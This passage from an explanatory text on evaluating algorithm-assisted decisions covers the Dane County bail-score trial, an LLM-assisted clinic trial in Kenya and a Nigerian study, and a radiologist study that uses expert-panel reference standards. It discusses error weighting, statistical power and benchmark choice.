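Counting errors gives the same weight to an unnecessary bail order and to a new crime by somebody whom the judge released. Few people would weigh them equally, and they would not all depart from equality in the same direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate a weighted total:

loss = false negatives + *w* × false positives

If *w* is 1, both errors count the same. If *w* is 2, an unnecessary bail order counts as twice as bad as a failure, and if *w* is 0.1, a tenth as bad.

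In the last example, the tool alone is certainly worse than the judge if *w* is above about 1.1. It is certainly better if *w* is below about 0.12, meaning a failure is more than eight times as bad as unnecessary bail. Between these values, which is better depends on the unknown outcomes.

The weights given to the two types of error can also reverse a comparison between assisted and unassisted decisions. Suppose the assisted judge had released 750 people, of whom 150 failed. There would be ten more false negatives than without advice and 40 fewer false positives, so the advice would reduce errors by 30. But if a failure is five times as bad as unnecessary bail, avoiding 40 cases of unnecessary bail offsets only eight of the ten extra failures, and the assisted decisions are worse overall.

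The choice of *w* is a value judgement that no trial can settle. It is also partly a choice about whose harm to give more weight, because false negatives mostly harm victims and false positives mostly harm arrested people.

### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of this kind that Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab and the county ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. If the number was even, court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the history behind them. Prosecutors did not know the next number, so they could not steer a case into either group. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job or family,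 none of which the PSA uses.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the trial's cases, and present the results as an illustration of their method. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 70 percent of cases when she had not seen it and in 75.5 percent when she had. She set cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, so the advice seems to have changed who had to post bail more than how many did.

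Agreeing with the recommendation more often did not clearly make the judge's decisions more accurate. None of the changes in false positives, false negatives or total errors was statistically significant, either overall or in any racial or sex group. The researchers also found no significant evidence that seeing the recommendation made the judge better at choosing when to override it.

Imai and colleagues published raw counts from a slightly earlier version of the data, and these counts are enough to repeat the calculation for three outcomes. The figures are in percentage points of all cases.

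| What counts as failing | Change in false negatives | Change in false positives | Change in all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a hearing | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| New crime | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| New violent crime | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 |

The advice looks slightly helpful when judged by one outcome and slightly harmful when judged by the other two, although the decisions are the same in each row. The margin of error is about seven points for the first two outcomes and five for the third, so the differences may well be due to chance. But they show how much the assessment could depend on the choice of outcome, even among three that the same tool predicts.

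Ben-Michael and colleagues seem generous in describing their estimates as relatively precise. They calculate that a trial with 2,000 cases would have only about a 30 percent chance of detecting a five-point change in errors. These data cannot rule out an improvement of that size, which would matter a great deal to a court.

### The full trial and the limits of bail

In the final report on the whole trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58 percent when it was not. Outcomes barely changed. An arrest for a new crime followed in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it, and the two groups did not differ significantly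 in violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail before the case ended or racial fairness.

Ben-Michael and colleagues mention earlier before-and-after studies of reforms that included the PSA, which had conflicting results. Two found more releases and no change in failures, one found fewer failures, and another found a temporary rise in releases followed by more missed hearings. The randomized result deserves more weight than these comparisons, although it comes from a single county.

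Comparing arrest rates and comparing errors are different tests, though both use outcomes. If the advice persuades a judge to release someone who would never have failed, there is one fewer false positive but the same number of arrests. Arrests fall only if the judge sets bail for people whom bail would stop from offending.

Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail. They consider this a likely reason for the lack of any effect. If bail hardly changes what people do, even a perfect risk score could do little to reduce crime by improving bail decisions.

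This exposes a weakness in the error table. As with Anna and Ben, a judge scores well for finding risk, whether or not her decision does any good. Suppose 27 of 100 people would be arrested again on a signature bond, and bail would stop only five of them. A judge who sets bail for all 27 and nobody else makes no errors by the table, yet 22 of her bail orders prevent no crime. Imai and colleagues had tried to separate people whom bail would stop from those who would offend anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked only at what happens on a signature bond, because also considering what happens under bail requires stronger assumptions, but they acknowledge that the right decision may depend on both.

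Danser and colleagues' other explanation is that the PSA did not predict behaviour well in Dane County. People with high scores for missed hearings missed only modestly more hearings than people with low scores. However, this comparison covers only people who spent at least one day out of jail. If judges kept the riskiest high-scoring people in jail, those released would look safer than the whole high-scoring group, so selective labels may have made the PSA look less accurate than it is.

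### The PSA and Llama 3 on their own

The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge set it in a quarter. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following the PSA's recommendations would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge's decisions, with no clear difference in false negatives. Total errors would also have been significantly higher for non-white arrestees.

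Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues conclude that the PSA alone is less accurate than the judge. For new crime among all arrestees, this depends on how bad unnecessary bail is considered to be relative to a new crime. The judge is clearly better if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad, but the comparison is inconclusive if the two are equally bad. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. In an earlier version of the article (2024), they also reported thresholds of 1.63 for missed hearings and 0.35 for violent crime, so for violent crime the judge was clearly better even at equal weights.

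Violent crime is also the rarest of the three, with about 5 percent of arrestees arrested for one. As with child-abuse investigations, the stricter policy tends to have lower plain accuracy when the event is uncommon.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the judge, comparing her unassisted decisions with a policy of never setting cash bail. The policy did better if unnecessary bail is considered more than about twice as bad as a new crime. For non-white arrestees, the judge did better only if a new crime is considered at least 11 times as bad as unnecessary bail. If the two are considered equally bad, the data could not show that she did better than the policy.

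The researchers also looked for types of cases where the advice might help. The best rule they found would show the PSA only when the violence flag is on and the other two scores are fairly high. It would reduce errors by only about one percentage point, and the gain might shrink in new cases.

Because the method can score any set of recommendations on old cases, the researchers also tested Llama 3, an open-weight language model that Meta released in April 2024. They told it to act as a judge in Dane County and gave it the same facts about each person that the PSA uses. Its recommendations were harsher than the human judge's decisions in every group, with substantially more false positives and more errors overall.

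Llama 3 is now an old model, so this result is weak evidence of what current models could do. The test also put the model at a disadvantage. It was not given the police officer's account, which the judge had in every case, and the prompt asked for a decision first and an explanation afterwards, so it could not reason before deciding. The prompt also did not mention how often released people are arrested again. Researchers could give a current model more information and time to reason and score it on the same cases, without using its answers to decide anyone's bail.

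### A judge who sees half the scores

The calculation of false positives assumes that the advice affects arrested people's behaviour only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues argue that the trial meets this condition because arrested people did not know whether the judge had seen a score. But the prosecuting and defence lawyers saw the printout too, and the recommendation also covered the level of county supervision after release, which the analysis leaves out.

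If judges who see a high score order closer supervision, and this stops ten released people from failing, the assisted group has ten fewer false negatives, which is a real benefit. It also has ten more true negatives, which the formula converts into ten fewer false positives, although nobody was spared bail. Supervision could also make the advice look worse if closer watching leads officers to catch more offences.

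The method also assumes that seeing the score in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt this. They describe the trial as having a single judge, who saw the score in about half of her cases. (The final report mentions more than one commissioner, the county's title for the officials who hold these hearings.) People like to decide consistently, so the judge might ignore the score, or apply what she has learned from it to the cases without one. Either habit would make decisions in the two groups of cases more alike.

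Raji and Liu model three ways in which the design of an experiment can change how often a judge follows advice:

- **Exposure.** The judge follows the advice more as she sees it in a larger share of her cases.
- **Limited capacity.** She follows it less as she sees more high-risk warnings.
- **Low trust.** She follows it less as she sees it make more mistakes.

A judge may follow the tool more often when she sees its score in more of her cases. Suppose the tool would set bail for ten more people in 100 than she would. She follows it in 40 percent of disagreements if she sees the score in half her cases, and in 60 percent if she sees it in all of them. A trial that showed her the score in half her cases would find that the advice adds four bail orders per 100 cases with the score, but a county that adopted it for every case would get six. A trial could also exaggerate the effect, because a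 judge who takes ten warnings a day seriously may start to ignore them when there are 20.

Their evidence for these patterns in bail hearings is indirect. They draw on research in psychology and medicine, and use the Dane County data to simulate judges who behave as the models assume. In these simulations, changing how the cases with scores were divided among judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten in one group of arrestees and hardly at all in another. This shows that the problem could be large, but doesn't establish that it was in Dane County. The third pattern may matter less in bail cases, because a judge often doesn't learn what happened to one person before she decides the next case.

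Imai and colleagues tested whether the score in one case affected decisions in later ones and found no significant evidence that it did. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected the effect they have in mind. It checks whether the order of the cases matters, but the judge gets the score in half of the cases whatever their order. Researchers would need to vary that share to find out whether it matters.

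One way to test the score is to show it to some judges in every case and to others in none. Judges differ a good deal in how strict they are, so with only three in each group, a difference in bail rates could arise just because the stricter judges ended up in the same group. A convincing trial would need many judges, probably from several counties, and their courts would have to agree on what counts as a failure.

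## Clinic visits judged by a panel of doctors and by patients' recovery

Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI assistant in roughly the way a convincing bail trial would require. Some of its clinicians had the AI's advice at every visit, and the others never had it. Researchers could also phone patients afterwards regardless of the treatment they had received, so outcomes were available for every kind of decision, unlike in bail cases. Two studies from 2025 scored the visits by doctors' judgments of the written notes and by how the patients fared.

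### AI Consult

In Kenya, clinical officers provide most primary care. They train for three years, complete a year's internship, and see patients on their own. At Penda they type their notes into an electronic record, which AI Consult checks in the background. Whenever an officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, with instructions that include a summary of clinical guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggestion. Green means no concern, and yellow marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red produces a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge, but she can still keep her original decision.

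NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold until she saw a yellow alert about his raised heart rate. She listened to his heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time.

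Unlike the child-welfare tools and the bail score, AI Consult has no predictive target, because Penda uses a general-purpose model with written instructions. Evaluators therefore cannot judge clinicians' decisions against such a target, but they can still count how often clinicians follow the advice.

### The 2025 study

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a rollout from 30 January to 18 April 2025 in which Penda gave the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. Two swapped digits seem to explain the difference, because the paper gives the assisted group as 20,589 visits and OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives it as 20,859. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis,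 and all but one of the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

In the first month, clinicians with the assistant often ignored its red alerts. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote it, coached clinicians who rarely used it, and told each clinician how they compared with their peers. The main results cover the period after this campaign began.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits from the whole rollout. They read each visit's notes, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan without knowing whether the clinician had the assistant. They rated the history-taking, choice of tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as an error. Errors were less common with the assistant, by 32 percent in history-taking, 10 percent in the choice of tests, 16 percent in diagnosis and 13 percent in treatment.

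These are relative reductions. The paper also reports that the assistant prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or 7.2 errors per 100. Combined with the relative reduction, this implies that the panel found treatment errors in about 57 percent of unassisted visits, and the same calculation gives about 35 percent for diagnostic errors. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that these unusually high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. Physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (a kappa of 0.22 for treatment). As with the trainee screeners, however, random disagreement tends to hide a real improvement.

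Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits and asked whether they felt better. Among those who answered, 3.8 percent in the assisted group and 4.3 percent in the unassisted group said they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The comparison is weak because only about 39 percent of patients answered. The panel had found a treatment error in more than half of the unassisted visits, but fewer than one in 20 of the unassisted patients who answered said they felt no better, so most of what the panel called errors evidently did not stop people from recovering.

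### The randomized trial

The second study began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. In this cluster-randomized trial, they randomly assigned clinicians rather than individual patients, giving AI Consult to 52 clinical officers and not to another 51. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and the health organisation PATH sponsored it.

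Six Kenyan family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. They rated the assisted visits higher on diagnosis (adjusted odds ratio 1.74), completeness of the notes (1.68) and treatment plan (1.71). The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. If 70 percent of unassisted visits had an appropriate diagnosis, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 80 percent of assisted visits did. All three differences were far too large to be due to chance.

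The trial's main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which researchers checked by telephoning patients on days 3 and 14. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 assisted patients (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 unassisted patients (2.0 percent). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95 percent interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not show that the assistant prevented failures.

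Treatment failure reflects both patients' recovery and physicians' judgements of their care. Before the results were in, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) described the aim as reducing how many patients return with unresolved problems or need emergency care. The trial's definition of failure also includes safety events that require judging the care itself, such as missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions. Two of the same six physicians reviewed each reported event and decided whether it counted as a failure and whether it was related to the original visit. They did not know the patient's group or see the assistant's advice.

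The outcome-based benchmark therefore depends partly on worker judgement. But the physicians could judge only events that came to light, so they would probably never have seen a needless prescription that caused no trouble. Hospital admissions and deaths depend less on judgement, but only 14 assisted and 17 unassisted patients had either.

Return visits also depend partly on what patients expect. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9 percent of patients prescribed inappropriate medication sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3 percent of those who received only appropriate medication. Some patients may go elsewhere because a clinician rightly refused them an antibiotic. If the assistant encouraged such refusals, it could improve prescribing but also cause return visits.

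### More failures but lower odds

NPR reported a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the rates as 2.2 percent with the assistant and 2.0 percent without it, a slight increase. Both describe the same patients, but NPR used the adjusted odds ratio and the university used the raw rates.

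The two can show opposite effects if the assisted patients were concentrated in clinics where failures were more common even without the assistant. Suppose there are two clinics, and the assistant reduces failures by a quarter in each.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with the assistant | 84 of 2,800 (3%) | 9 of 1,200 (0.75%) | 93 of 4,000 (2.3%) |
| Failures without it | 48 of 1,200 (4%) | 28 of 2,800 (1%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

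The assisted group has more failures overall because most of its patients went to clinic A. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion and shows the reduction of a quarter.

The real clinics were very unevenly divided. Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 assisted patients and 401 unassisted ones, while Pipeline clinic had 90 assisted and 585 unassisted. Penda had split the clinicians within each clinic in the 2025 rollout, but the trial's paper doesn't describe doing this. Its statistical model instead allows each clinic and each clinician to have a different underlying failure rate. If a few clinicians in one group have many failures, the model attributes some of those failures to those clinicians and fewer to the assistant.

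The adjusted ratio is the better estimate of the assistant's effect, because the raw rates partly reflect differences between clinics. But it warrants some caution because its direction depends on the adjustment, especially with only about 100 failures in each group. The researchers also lost contact with 61 assisted patients and 29 unassisted ones, whose outcomes are unknown.

In a further analysis, the estimates favoured the assistant at 14 of the 16 clinics. These 14 estimates are not independent confirmations, because the analysis pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, which also favoured the assistant.

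### Rare failures and the size of the trial

A trial can easily miss a real effect on a rare event. Researchers usually want a trial to have 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For two groups of equal size, the smallest difference that a trial can detect with this power is roughly:

detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

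Here *p* is the failure rate without the assistant and *n* is the number of patients in each group. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, and 0.84, which gives 80 percent power. With a *p* of 0.02 and about 4,650 patients in each group, the result is 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points. The assistant would have to cut failures by 40 percent, from 2.0 to 1.2 percent.

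That detectable difference does not allow for clustering. Patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, so 90 patients of one clinician provide less information than 90 patients of 90 different clinicians. When Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that clustering would increase the number of patients they needed by half. With that allowance, the detectable difference grows to about 1.0 point, or half the failure rate, which is the effect they had planned for.

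The researchers had planned for a failure rate of 2 percent without the assistant, and the actual rate was 2.0 percent, although their paper says that failures were rarer than expected. The difficulty was instead that they had planned for such a large effect.

The 2025 study gives some idea of what effect to expect. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the errors the assistant prevents were as dangerous as the rest, then 13 percent fewer errors would mean 13 percent fewer failures, and the failure rate would fall from 2.0 to about 1.75 percent. Some patients fail to recover despite good treatment, which would make the effect smaller, but red alerts are meant to catch the most dangerous errors, which would make it larger.

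The same formula, turned around, gives the number of patients that a trial would need (to the nearest thousand).

| Effect to detect | Patients per group | Allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Failures fall from 2.0% to 1.0% (the trial's plan) | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures fall from 2.0% to 1.5% (close to the trial's estimate) | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Failures fall from 2.0% to 1.75% (13% fewer) | 49,000 | 74,000 |
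| Hospital admissions and deaths fall by a quarter from 0.37% | 68,000 | 101,000 |

Halving the effect a trial is meant to detect quadruples the number of patients it needs. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the trial's senior authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Judging by the table, detecting an effect of 13 percent would take roughly that many, but about 37,000 would be enough if the trial's own estimate of the effect is right.

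Failures are rare partly because many of the illnesses that people bring to a clinic go away by themselves, as Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's authors, says in the University of Birmingham's announcement. A clinician can misjudge a cold without affecting how long it lasts. The eight-day calls in the 2025 study support his point, since nearly everyone who answered felt better despite the errors that the panel had found.

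Researchers could learn more from the same number of patients by concentrating on visits that produced a red alert. To find comparable visits without the assistant, they could run the model on the notes without showing anyone the result, as Penda did in 2025. In that study, diagnostic errors fell by 31.5 percent among visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 16 percent overall. Comparing red-alert visits with and without the assistant would be imperfect, because clinicians who have it learn to avoid some red alerts, and the alerts that remain may come from harder cases.

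### Benefits that take longer than two weeks

Some benefits might take longer than 14 days to appear, as with cancer screening, which needs years of follow-up to evaluate. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, an alert led a clinician to add iron-deficiency anaemia to a diagnosis of tonsillitis. Treating the anaemia could help the patient a lot over several months without affecting whether the tonsillitis cleared up. Treating high blood pressure might also show no benefit within 14 days, because the condition may not harm a patient until years later.

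If the assistant had such delayed benefits, clinicians who used it should have found and treated more of these conditions. The trial found no sign of this for high blood pressure. Clinicians newly diagnosed it in 4.7 percent of assisted adults and 5.5 percent of unassisted ones, and started treatment for 23 assisted and 36 unassisted adults. They also identified slightly fewer assisted patients as being at risk of diabetes. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the assistant had already identified some of these patients as diabetic. This is possible, but almost the same number of patients started diabetes treatment in both groups (24 and 25). Longer follow-up might reveal benefits for other conditions, but these results give little reason to expect large ones.

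### Reading the notes and seeing the patient

The panels in both Kenyan studies judged clinicians' written notes, which the assistant also used to give its advice. By the end of the 2025 study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the assistant and 490 without it. A clinician who adds that a child has no stiff neck will get a better rating, whether an alert from the assistant prompted her to examine the neck or only to record a check she had already done.

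Korom and colleagues found a 13 percent reduction in treatment errors when physicians rated the visits and a 22 percent reduction when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did. They acknowledge that the larger reduction could be because one language model was grading notes that clinicians had revised to pass another model's checks.

Better notes can also reflect better care. Njeri listened to the baby's heart because of an alert about what she had recorded. The physicians in the 2025 study found fewer wrong medications and fewer incorrect main diagnoses, which are not just gaps in the record. To tell whether care improved or only the notes did, researchers need somebody who has examined the patient.

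Abaluck, Pless and colleagues ran such a test at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). Community health workers, who have less training than the physicians there, saw 660 patients. For each patient, they wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then independently examined and treated each patient, and later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without being told which was which.

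After 95 percent of visits, the health workers reported that the advice had helped them provide better care, and they changed what they prescribed for more than half of the patients. But the physicians who had seen the patients found something wrong with 64 percent of the original plans and about 63 percent of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

For 59 of the patients, academic physicians who had not met them also rated both plans from the written notes. They found errors in 63 percent of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. The physicians who had examined these patients rated the same plans and reported a fall of only four points, which was again well within what chance could produce.

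This is the best evidence that a panel of readers can see an improvement that a doctor in the room would not, but it doesn't show that the readers were wrong. The disagreement seems to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academic physicians valued the extra care more highly. The academic physicians had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, but the physicians on site may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to take the tablets. The researchers picked these 59 patients because the on-site physicians' ratings were extreme or had changed a lot, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

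Abaluck and colleagues used laboratory tests as a standard that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the plans. After the model's comments, health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infection, but only one extra test of each kind came back positive. They also dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative. The rate of wrong treatment for these three conditions did not fall significantly.

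The Kenyan trial's figures on particular treatments show no clear improvement. Among patients with a fever, 76 percent of the assisted group and 79 percent of the unassisted group received antibiotics, and correct use of antibiotics did not differ significantly. With only 145 and 170 patients in these groups, the trial could have missed a moderate improvement. But if treatment had improved as broadly as the panel's ratings suggest, some sign of it would probably have appeared here or in the treatment of high blood pressure.

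### Following the alerts

Measuring agreement with the assistant gives a different result for the same clinicians. The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 percent of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6 percent of cases.

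| What the clinician did | Alerts | Response justified, according to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The panel almost always approved when clinicians did everything the assistant advised and almost always disapproved when they did not. If the panel was right, the clinicians often failed to follow good advice, and an assistant they followed more often might have prevented more failures. This would help explain why better advice did not clearly improve outcomes.

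The panel and the model had only the written record to work from. A clinician may have skipped a recommended test because the patient could not pay for it, and not written that down. One clinician in the 2025 study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. The 71.6 percent probably includes many real mistakes, but it could also include sensible overrides whose reasons nobody recorded. In Nigeria, about half of the model's recommendations would have moved the plan closer to that of the physician who examined the patient, a much less favorable result than the 92 percent in Kenya.

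An earlier review shows the danger of treating agreement as success. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians examine 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get the assistant's advice. The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and clinicians had adopted 67 of them at least in part. Counting how often clinicians followed the advice would have recorded all 67 as successes. The researchers found no patient who was harmed as a result.

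The Nigerian health workers were not much better at choosing which advice to follow. They acted on about a third of the recommendations, and 58 percent of those moved the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 53 percent of all recommendations.

Penda made agreement with the assistant a management target during the 2025 rollout. It tracked the share of visits in which the last alert was still red and told clinicians how they ranked. The share fell from between 35 and 40 percent to 20 percent with the assistant and stayed at about 40 percent without it. The measure has some value. The panel found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits that ended on a red alert about treatment, compared with 34 percent of those that ended on green. But for the choice of tests, the error rate did not differ by colour. Clinicians can also clear some alerts by rewriting the note, so pressure to reduce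 red alerts may improve the notes more than the care.

### Two readings of the trial

Mateen expects the assistant to have an "important incremental effect", and there is a reasonable case for this. The panel saw clear improvements, the adjusted estimate leans towards fewer failures, and the interval includes a reduction of more than 40 percent in the odds of failure. The trial may also have understated what the assistant can do. Many clinicians in the unassisted group had probably used it during the earlier rollout. Korom and colleagues found signs that clinicians learn from its alerts, which would have improved care in both groups if the lessons lasted. The trial also added no incentives to follow the advice. In 2025, treatment errors fell by only 4 percent in the first month, before Penda's campaign to get clinicians to use the assistant.

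A sceptic can reply that treatment failure, which the researchers chose as the main measure because it matters to patients, did not clearly improve. The improvements were in ratings of notes, and in Nigeria the physicians who examined the patients saw hardly any gain. On this reading, the assistant mostly helps clinicians write notes that other doctors rate highly.

The sceptic seems right that the evidence so far has established better notes but not healthier patients. However, the trial is also weak evidence against a benefit, because it would probably have missed a reduction of a fifth or a quarter in failures. Both Kenyan studies used versions of GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and a newer one might give better advice.

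A clinic might still reasonably use the assistant without proof that it prevents failures. The model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower in the assisted group. The trial found no sign of harm, although it was too small to rule out rare harms. Added time for clinicians could be a bigger drawback than the price. In the 2025 study, the typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the assistant and 13.0 without it, while in the trial it took 11 minutes in both groups. Njeri's team sometimes sees five or six patients an hour, and at that pace an extra three minutes per visit would mean turning some patients away or making them wait.

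## Medical images judged by expert panels and by cancers found later

Expert opinion should be a better reference standard for medical images than it was for clinic visits, because a panel of radiologists can look at the same X-ray as the colleague it is judging, while the physicians who rated Penda's notes never saw the patients. Researchers still have to decide which experts to ask and what to show them, and a panel can only judge what an image appears to show. For breast cancer, researchers can also check an outcome, because some tumours that screening misses cause symptoms within a year or two.

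### A panel of five chest radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's hospitals. For each patient, the radiologists used a slider to estimate how likely a condition was, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

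All the radiologists saw the X-ray, and the researchers randomly varied whether they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that computes a probability for each condition from the image alone. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can change a diagnosis. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung is probably pus from an infection if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

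Most of the radiologists read each patient's case once. Another 33, at a hospital group in Vietnam, read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. Another 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. These repeated readings show how a radiologist's opinion of a patient changes when she sees the AI's prediction.

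The reference standard comes from five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, who read all 324 cases with the clinical history. A condition counts as present if the average probability they gave it is above 50 percent. This is a worker-based benchmark, and Agarwal and colleagues state that "accuracy" in their paper means agreement with this panel, not with the truth.

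The researchers had good reasons to use an expert panel, which gave an answer for every patient, instead of medical records. Many chest conditions have no definitive test. For example, apart from imaging, only surgery or an autopsy can confirm an enlarged heart. Where a test does exist, doctors order it mainly when a radiologist suspects something, which creates selective labels: the records lack test results for most other patients.

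### What the AI and the history added

The main results cover two broad conditions: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it. Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI, CheXpert, with the radiologists using AUC, the chance that the AI or a radiologist gives a higher probability to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. CheXpert scored 0.85, better than 78 percent of the radiologists.

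Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 percent closer to those predictions, but on average no closer to the panel's verdict. Having the clinical history moved their estimates 4 percent closer to the panel's verdict, a small but statistically significant improvement.

The AI's average effect was about zero because its gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Its predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it gave a mid-range probability. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had confidently ruled a condition out.

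The radiologists' recommendations are harder to score than their probabilities. The recommendations agreed with the panel in 73 percent of cases, but accuracy is as poor a measure here as in child-abuse screening. The panel found these conditions in only about 15 percent of cases, so a radiologist who never recommended follow-up would have scored about 85 percent. The radiologists' choices imply that they typically consider a missed diagnosis about twice as bad as a false alarm, so it makes sense for them to recommend follow-up even when the probability of a condition is only about one in three. Scoring against the panel counts many of these cautious recommendations as errors.

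### Other ways to build the answer key

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with several other reference standards and found the same general pattern. The detailed figures are in the November 2025 version of their paper. The effects below are changes, in percentage points, in the average distance between a radiologist's probability and the standard, so a negative number is an improvement. The margin of error is 0.6 to 0.8 points.

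| Reference standard | Effect of the AI alone | Effect of the history alone | Radiologists whom the AI outperforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai panel, average above 50% | +0.3 | −0.9 | 78% |
| Same panel, average above 30% | −0.1 | −1.1 | 78% |
| Same panel, only cases with a clear verdict | +0.7 | −0.4 | 61% |
| Other participants, who saw the history | +0.8 | −1.4 | 43% |
| Other participants, who saw only the X-ray | +1.9 | +0.3 | 48% |

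The AI does not clearly help by any of these standards, and by the last one it clearly does harm. The researchers also used the panel's average probability as a standard, without turning it into a yes or no, and found that the AI reduced the distance by 0.6 points, which is on the edge of statistical significance. The lack of a large average benefit therefore seems fairly solid.

The measured benefit of the history disappears when the answer key comes from people who did not have it. This is almost inevitable, because a radiologist who learns from the history that a patch is probably a tumour will disagree with colleagues who saw only the image. The Mount Sinai panel is the better standard because it had the history too. But if some histories are misleading, they could mislead the radiologist and the panel in the same way, and their shared error would count as an improvement.

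The AI's rank among the radiologists depends most on which standard is used. It outperforms 78 percent of them by the specialists' standard, but only 43 percent by the standard of their own peers. As with the trainee screeners, the peers' standard probably makes the participants look more accurate than they are, because it hides the mistakes they share. There is more reason to trust the specialists, but nobody has checked their verdicts against anything else. The two standards agree in 89 percent of cases. This is only limited reassurance, because the other 11 percent is almost as large as the share in which the specialists found any condition.

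### What an ideal reader would conclude

The panel's verdict shows whether a radiologist reached the expected answer, but not whether she made good use of her information. For that, Agarwal and colleagues compare her with a Bayesian reader, an imaginary person who has the same information and combines it by the rules of probability. The calculation uses odds, as in the Kenyan trial:

odds after seeing the AI = odds before × likelihood ratio

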